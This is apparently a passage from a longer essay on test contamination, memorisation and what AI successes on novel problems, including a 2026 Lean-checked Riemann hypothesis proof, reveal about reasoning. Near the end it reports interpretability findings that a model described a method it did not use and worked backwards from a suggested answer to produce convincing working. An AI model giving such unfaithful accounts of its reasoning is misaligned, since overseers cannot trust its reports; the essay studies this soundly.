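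*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a clearer pattern using a very simple measure, *unigram cross-entropy*, which is the average of −log₂(frequency in the corpus) over a benchmark's words. A word that makes up a thousandth of the corpus contributes about 10 bits, and one that makes up a millionth contributes about 20. In every benchmark tested, a lower average predicted a higher score. Choosing training documents to lower the average also raised the score, which is stronger evidence because the benchmark's difficulty stayed the same. The measure ignores word order, so a solution and a scrambled list of its words get the same value.

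Sharma and Chopra tested stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on programming tasks that also keep the problem the same while changing its form. For each language, the table gives the number of GitHub repositories tagged with it and the best score any model achieved with any of the five prompting methods.

| Language | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
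| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Among the five rare languages, scores don't consistently rise with the number of repositories. Befunge-98 has the highest score but fewer repositories than Brainfuck or Whitespace. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning, which may be hard for a model however many examples it has seen. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average, far less than tools did in the follow-up study.

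### Invented logical operators

Models can also handle unfamiliar rules without losing accuracy. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) compared familiar logical operators, such as AND and OR, with operators under invented names. Each problem included a table that defined the operator. For example, "A BLIF B" is true only if A is true and B is false. If A is true, B is false and C is true, then A BLIF B is true, but (A BLIF B) BLIF C is false because C is true.

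One invented name, ZENT, stood for XOR, a standard operator that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Comparing ZENT with XOR isolates the effect of the name. These are the scores for chains of five operations:

| Model | Familiar operators | Invented operators | ZENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 96% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 98% |
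| QwQ-32B | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5% | 87.5% | 96% |

The first three models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did about equally well with familiar and invented operators. Llama's gap between the two was 11 points and grew to 28 with eight operations. But Llama still got 96% of the eight-step ZENT problems right, so the unfamiliar name was not the main difficulty. Its mistakes on five-step problems were mostly on two of the four other invented operators, whose tables may be harder to use.

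A model can be equally accurate on familiar and new problems but write more to solve the new ones. In the five-step problems, GPT-4o wrote an average of 141 tokens for the familiar operators and 343 for the invented ones. It answered AND and OR problems with a single word. When Rao and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, accuracy on invented operators fell by 30 to 54 points, because the limit cut off the reasoning. A test that allowed only short answers would therefore have shown a large effect of novelty, which would have almost disappeared with long answers.

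GPT-4o sometimes gave answers that were too short even without a length limit. On two-step problems with TARN, an invented name for "neither A nor B", it wrote about five tokens and was right 36% of the time. On three-step problems it wrote about 321 tokens and was right 98% of the time. Telling it to look up each row of the table raised its two-step score by 62 points. Testers should therefore record the length of a solver's answers as well as their accuracy.

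The study is better evidence about surface distance than about method distance. The invented operators are standard logic functions with new names, and the solver uses the same procedure for all of them: look up a row and carry the result forward. The models' success doesn't show that they would do equally well if they had to find a procedure themselves.

### Adding exact copies to the training data

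A tester can measure the effect of exposure directly by changing the training data. The simplest way is to train the model on copies of the test itself. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 test problems with their solutions. Models that saw up to 10 copies scored close to those that saw none, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

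The models had memorised the text without learning the mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. Even a little randomness in the choice of words could undo the gain, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. In one comparison, a commonly used randomness setting cut the score to a fortieth. Further training on new text also weakened the effect of the copies.

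These models had at most 344 million weights and could solve almost none of the MATH problems without training on copies of them. The experiment therefore shows how memorising helps a solver that lacks the skill. A model that can already solve half the problems in a benchmark may learn something more general from the same copies.

### Adding semantic duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of the "seen" half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. For MuSR's 250 murder mysteries, they made semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree of facts or by changing facts that did not affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items. As a comparison, they trained Olmo 3 on texts from its corpus that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates.

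Each of the three benchmarks had a second benchmark as a control. The controls contain the same kinds of problems: mysteries in TrueDetective, science questions in ARC-Challenge, and programming exercises in HumanEval.

| Benchmark and training texts | Seen items | Unseen items | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before this training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
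| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MuSR, merely similar texts | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| ZebraLogic, before this training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| ZebraLogic, merely similar texts | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP, before this training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
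| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP, merely similar texts | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised scores by about 20 points on seen and unseen items alike. This is probably because every mystery requires the solver to compare two suspects' means, motive and opportunity, so the method distance between mysteries is small. MBPP's exercises need many different methods, and exact copies there raised scores by 16.6 points on seen items but only 2.4 on unseen ones.

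Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised scores by 8.7 points on seen items and 7.2 on unseen ones. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gains are uncertain. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered scores by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the alterations made the training puzzles and their solutions too different from the test. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic and on duplicates of every MBPP exercise, so its "unseen" items were not all new to it.

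Training on texts that were merely similar to test items produced no clear gain on any benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains come from duplication rather than topical similarity. This comparison is weak for MuSR because even the closest texts in the corpus were not very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.40. The model also improved on unseen mysteries after training on duplicates of other mysteries, and that gain must come from practice with the same kind of puzzle. Training on freshly generated mysteries that duplicate no test item would show whether duplicates are necessary.

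### Realistic amounts of duplication

Training only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced. The replacements were four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. Four in 10,000 is the rate they had estimated for each MBPP exercise in Olmo 3's data. After ten passes through the examples, the scores on unseen mysteries were:

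| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The Olmo 3 result is the least certain. After five passes, its scores with and without duplicates were almost the same, and the gap that appeared later was partly due to the score without duplicates falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. All three models also started near 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects, so some of the gain may come from learning how to approach this kind of story.

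The amount of duplication may also be higher than in real training, since the MBPP estimate may be too high and MuSR had no known duplicates in Olmo 3's corpus. Ten passes exposed a model to duplicates of each seen mystery 40 times. But developers who deliberately generate many versions of a problem could match or exceed that.

### Shallow generalization

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain *shallow generalization* if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Such a gain is more than memorisation, but narrower than the ability the benchmark is named after. For example, a pupil who practises twenty questions about handshakes and tournaments will probably do better on a new one about diplomats. If the test is called "combinatorics", readers may take the higher score as progress in the whole subject, although the pupil may be no better at counting the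 ways to arrange books on a shelf.

Neither held-out items from the same benchmark nor twin benchmarks can reveal this problem. In the MuSR experiment, a tester who compared seen and unseen mysteries would have found equal scores and might have concluded that contamination had no effect.

The evidence that the gains were shallow depends on the control benchmarks, which were weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. Those mysteries may be so hard for it that even an improvement in reasoning would not raise its score. ARC-Challenge has little to do with ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, so a flat score there is little evidence that the gains were shallow. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the control score by 11.7 points, so that gain was not shallow by the definition.

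Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control from the same field, one on which the model already scores well above chance. Several controls at increasing distances would be more informative. After training on MuSR duplicates, for instance, a tester could use new mysteries from the same program, then human-written mysteries that are easy enough for the model, then deduction problems without a story. If the gain disappears on the human-written mysteries, the model has learned the program's template. If it disappears only on the deduction problems, the model has learned something about weighing evidence in stories.

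## What success on distant problems shows about reasoning

The usual argument is that a solver who gets a problem right must have reasoned if the problem was far from everything the solver had seen. Reasoning here means choosing and carrying out steps that lead to the answer, instead of repeating an answer or a whole solution from memory. The argument works well for the pupil who has practised only handshakes, because the remembered answer is 66, and remembering it can't explain an answer of 54 diagonals.

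Each part of the argument can fail. The solver may have guessed or had help. The problem may have been closer to ones the solver had seen than the tester believed, because the search missed a copy. And a solver that doesn't recall an answer hasn't necessarily chosen the steps that lead to it. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but its designers chose the method.

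### How much one success proves

Suppose a tester is deciding between two descriptions of a solver. Under one, the solver can only recall, and it gets 90% of items right if its exposure contains a near copy and 2% otherwise. Under the other, it can derive answers and gets 60% right either way. The tester has found no copy, but there is a chance m that the search missed one. One success then favours derivation by

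odds = 0.60 ÷ (0.90m + 0.02(1 − m))

| Chance of a missed copy | Success rate with recall alone | Odds in favour of derivation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 30 to 1 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 21 to 1 |
| 10% | 10.8% | 5.6 to 1 |
| 50% | 46% | 1.3 to 1 |

The tester has to combine these odds with what they believed beforehand. If recall seemed four times as likely as derivation, odds of 5.6 to 1 make derivation only 1.4 times as likely as recall. On a multiple-choice test with five options, a solver without a copy still gets 20% right by guessing, so even a perfect search can't raise the odds above 3 to 1.

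Real searches can miss far more than 10%. A tester who read only the closest text in Olmo 3's corpus to each CodeForces problem would have called 71.6% of the problems new, but Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of about two-thirds of these among lower-ranked texts. With m at 66%, recall explains a success as well as derivation does. The 66% figure probably overstates the difficulty, because many of those duplicates were different problems with the same algorithm, and a solver that only recalls would not get 90% of such items right.

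### Why ten successes may count as one

If the search misses each copy independently, the odds multiply, so ten successes at 5.6 to 1 each give about 28 million to 1. But a search often misses copies for the same reason. For example, all ten problems might come from a practice website that the searched sample left out.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the search missed copies of all ten problems, a 90% chance that no copies exist, and the solver that can derive answers has a 90% success rate. That solver gets all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰. The solver that only recalls does so with probability 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, ignoring the chance of ten lucky guesses. The odds are 10 to 1 in favor of the solver that can derive answers, and a hundred successes would not improve them.

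With the original success rate of 60%, a perfect score is even evidence of recall. A solver that derives answers gets ten out of ten only 0.6% of the time, while the chance that copies exist and a solver that relies on recall gets all ten is 3.5%. A score of six out of ten would favour derivation by about 225 to 1. Nobody knows these success rates so exactly in practice, but a score well above the solver's usual score on equally difficult problems is a reason to search again for copies.

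Published filters for test material tend to miss the same duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran five of them on their CodeForces duplicates. Together the filters removed only 10.87%, but they would have removed about 18% if they had missed duplicates independently. They mostly compare wording, so a thoroughly reworded problem gets past them all. A second search adds more if it uses a different method or a different collection of text.

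A solver's successes can also share a cause. Seven of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős concern *Sidon sets*, sets of numbers such as {1, 2, 5} in which every sum of two members is different. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a single new insight could conceivably settle all seven, though this would surprise them. If it did, a tester should count the seven solutions as one idea.

### Models as approximate retrieval

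Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies planning, describes language models as doing *approximate retrieval*. As Spiesberger and colleagues summarise this view, some outputs combine nearby training documents, weighted by similarity. A model wouldn't need a copy of the solution, because it could blend several texts that each contain part of it. Finding no duplicate in the training data would then be weak evidence that the model reasoned.

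The best evidence for this view is that disguising a problem can greatly lower a model's score. Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4 planning problems about stacking blocks, and it solved roughly a third. When the group replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones but kept the rules, it solved almost none. A solver that worked from the stated rules should have done about equally well on both versions.

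Results from later models weakened this evidence. In 2024, the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. The wording still mattered a great deal, but a model that depended entirely on familiar wording could not have solved about half of the disguised problems.

Blending also explains essays better than it explains long proofs. A mixture of two good essays may still be a passable essay, but one wrong step invalidates a proof. If blending got each step right 99% of the time, a 1,000-step proof would be right only 0.004% of the time. The model would need some way to find and fix its mistakes. Kambhampati has proposed pairing language models with outside programs that check their suggestions. He would credit the checker with much of the reasoning, but someone assessing the whole system has less reason to separate the model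 from the checker, since people also check their guesses with pencil and paper.

### Intelligence as efficient adaptation

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Suppose one pupil solves the diagonal question after a single lesson on handshakes, and another after 10,000 exercises in counting pairs. Both give the same answer, but the first has shown more intelligence by this definition. A developer therefore can't present a high score gained through extensive practice as general ability. The definition also explains why Chollet divides by the length of the new solution and takes account of what the solver already had.

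However, how efficiently a solver learns doesn't show whether it derived a particular answer. The pupil with 10,000 exercises may still have had to work out that the sides of the polygon don't count. A language model is trained on far more mathematics than any person reads, so it may be an inefficient learner, but it may still derive a proof that no one has written.

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that the computation AI systems used to solve nine open problems cost an average of $110 per problem. He lists OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, separately at $2.7 million. These estimates are very uncertain because the companies publish little of the information needed to make them. Even exact costs would not measure efficiency in Chollet's sense, which depends on how much the system knew and practised beforehand.

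### Recombination as ordinary research

Solving a problem with known methods can still take reasoning. Few mathematicians use a method that nobody has used before in a typical year. Most proofs combine known results, and choosing the combination is much of the work. If a proof applies five tools in order, chosen from 1,000 known ones, there are 1,000⁵, or a million billion, possible sequences, so a solver who knows every tool still has to work out which sequence to use.

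In Alon and colleagues, Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find the unit distance disproof. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, and think it worth exploring other number systems at length. The same person had to know enough of the theory of those systems to see that existing theorems would complete the disproof. None of this required a new technique, but apparently no one had met all the conditions at once.

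Liu reports that, days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. That two companies' models reached the result so close together suggests that known methods were enough to find it. Neither model could have recalled a proof, because none existed.

People and models also continue one another's work. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog *Computational Complexity*, describes an example from September 2026. Hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tristan Buckmaster posted about progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Their work built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. A mathematician who extended that programme without AI would get credit for original research, so it would be inconsistent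 to call the same extension mere retrieval when a model contributes to it.

One objection is that a model may succeed by trying a huge number of combinations. Bloom says AI often gets surprising results by continuing along paths a person would have dismissed. Gowers, who also contributed to the paper by Alon and colleagues, was relieved that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim this happened.

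Binder has since compared AI and human results on the 300 open problems that mathematicians mention most often in paper titles and abstracts. Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up about a third of each group. Luck with counterexamples is therefore not a good general explanation of the AI results.

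A better objection is that tests with stated problems leave out part of what researchers do. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, use "figuring out" to mean creating the concepts and questions that make an investigation possible. One example is Robert Langlands's seventeen-page letter to André Weil, which started a programme that mathematicians are still pursuing. A benchmark of open problems can't test this, because someone has already chosen the questions.

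### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is unusually good evidence because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch, so nobody chose it after seeing what AI could do. With earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on this point.

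The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

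This rules out recall of a finished proof, since none existed, but it doesn't show how different the method was from known ones. The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a counterpart of the hypothesis that concerns equations over finite number systems. Stepanov limited the number of solutions by building a polynomial that has each solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 60 has at most 60 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root repeated five times, there are at most 12 solutions.

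Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. The new proof instead uses *theta lifts*, a known way of carrying highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested chaining about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), these lifts and other established tools give an upper limit for certain sums over primes. A zero to the right of the line at 1/2 would make those sums exceed that limit, and a known symmetry then excludes zeros to the left.

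The closest earlier method is probably Stepanov's, and the long chain of theta lifts is at least part of what the new proof adds. Mathematicians can't yet say how large an addition this is, because they can't count the new steps until they can list the main ones. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't fully prove any of them. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a much shorter derivation but doesn't derive the central arithmetic bound.

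The proof's length is a poor substitute for that list. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Alpöge first said an unpublished written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000. Many of those pages may be unnecessary, and unnecessary pages do not increase method distance.

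In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador measured the breadth of five Lean proofs by using software to assign their steps to 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, with an effective number of 12. It also had the highest share of links joining steps from different fields, at 29%. He reports that mathematicians have not yet identified any new type of mathematics in it, which fits the idea that the proof recombines existing mathematics from an unusually wide range of fields. But Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, sorted the steps by the names of files and results, so the figures are a better guide to which subjects the code mentions than to where its main ideas came from.

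It is also unclear how to divide the credit between the mathematician and the model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge steered the work from a simplified case to the corresponding setting for the full problem, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The solver was therefore a mathematician and a model together. The unit distance disproof is better evidence about a model alone, because OpenAI's model generated the mathematics in one attempt.

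In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) at first compared Alpöge to someone taking a book off a shelf in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. A reader objected that this made the discovery sound passive, and Persiflage agreed. The comparison also leaves out how hard it is to find the book. With 30 symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of 1,000 characters, and almost all of them are nonsense, so no one could find a proof there without a very good way of deciding where to look.

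### Does novelty matter if the training is wide enough?

Someone who uses a model for work may not care how it produces its answers. If a model has read almost everything, most tasks will be close to something it has seen, and even new tasks will mostly have familiar parts. The results of 2026 support this view. Between May and early December, AI systems and the people working with them resolved 32 of the 100 most-studied open problems on Binder's list, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The 32 include five of the top ten, so the most prominent problems were not noticeably less likely to be resolved.

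The weakness of this view is that many tasks, unlike mathematics, have neither an enormous written record nor proofs that a computer can check. If a tax rule changed yesterday, nearly every example a model has read will lead to the old answer, and the user may not notice. Similarly, the familiar answer to the handshake question for six couples, 66, is wrong if partners don't shake hands. Gains from training can also be shallow and limited to one benchmark. An employer can therefore ignore novelty only if the test tasks resemble the future work, including times when something changes.

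### When failure or familiarity misleads

Failure on a distant item is weaker evidence than success. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of a missed copy, the solver that derives answers fails 40% of the time and the one that only recalls fails 89%. One failure therefore favours recall by 2.2 to 1, whereas one success favours derivation by 5.6 to 1.

The test may also demand something besides reasoning, as FrontierMath Erdős does by requiring proofs in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that if Mathlib lacks a standard theorem that a model's argument needs, the model has to prove it in Lean first, which can take more work than the argument itself. The model also gets no credit for reducing the problem to another famous open problem, although mathematicians might value that. And some of the conjectures could be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case even perfect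 reasoning would fail.

Success on a familiar item is equally poor evidence of recall. When a copy is known to exist, the solver that recalls succeeds 90% of the time and the one that derives 60%, so a correct answer favours recall by only 1.5 to 1. Many people who have seen the handshake problem several times still work it out again because they've forgotten the number. Changing one condition is a better test. A pupil who answers 66 to the question about couples has probably repeated an old answer, while one who answers 60 has at least taken account of the change.

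### Inspecting how the solver got the answer

A finished solution shows little about how the solver found it. Hadari and Koberda point out that readers used to presume the author of a mathematics paper had engaged with its ideas, and that AI has undermined this presumption. The solver's rough work can show more, because it may include false starts and reasons for choosing one approach over another.

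Alon and colleagues quote part of the model's working on the unit distance disproof. In it, the model suggests that the best arrangements of points might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, which could be a source of counterexamples, and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." A solver that remembered a finished proof would not need a reason to look there. The model also took a harder route than necessary, as one would expect from a solver working out the proof for itself. It controlled the way many different primes factor, and Sawin saw after reading the proof that a single prime is enough.

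Written working is not a complete record, however. Gowers notes that a lot more thought could lie behind each step a model writes down. The working can also be misleading. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

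Another case from the same study matters more for contaminated tests. The researchers asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and suggested the answer was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. A solver that remembers the answer to a test item could produce convincing working in the same way.

Researchers can check for this by changing the model's computation as it runs. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represented Texas internally and then answered Austin. When researchers replaced its representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the intermediate step was part of how the model reached the answer. Researchers could similarly change the model's internal count of the polygon's sides in the diagonal question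 and see whether the final answer changes to match.

Examining a model's internal computations gives more direct evidence of derivation than searching its training data does, but so far only for short tasks. The Anthropic researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and none of those prompts needed anything like a research proof. The method also requires access to those computations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. It can show that a model used a particular step, but not whether the model learned that step from a nearly identical problem, so a tester would still need to search the training data.
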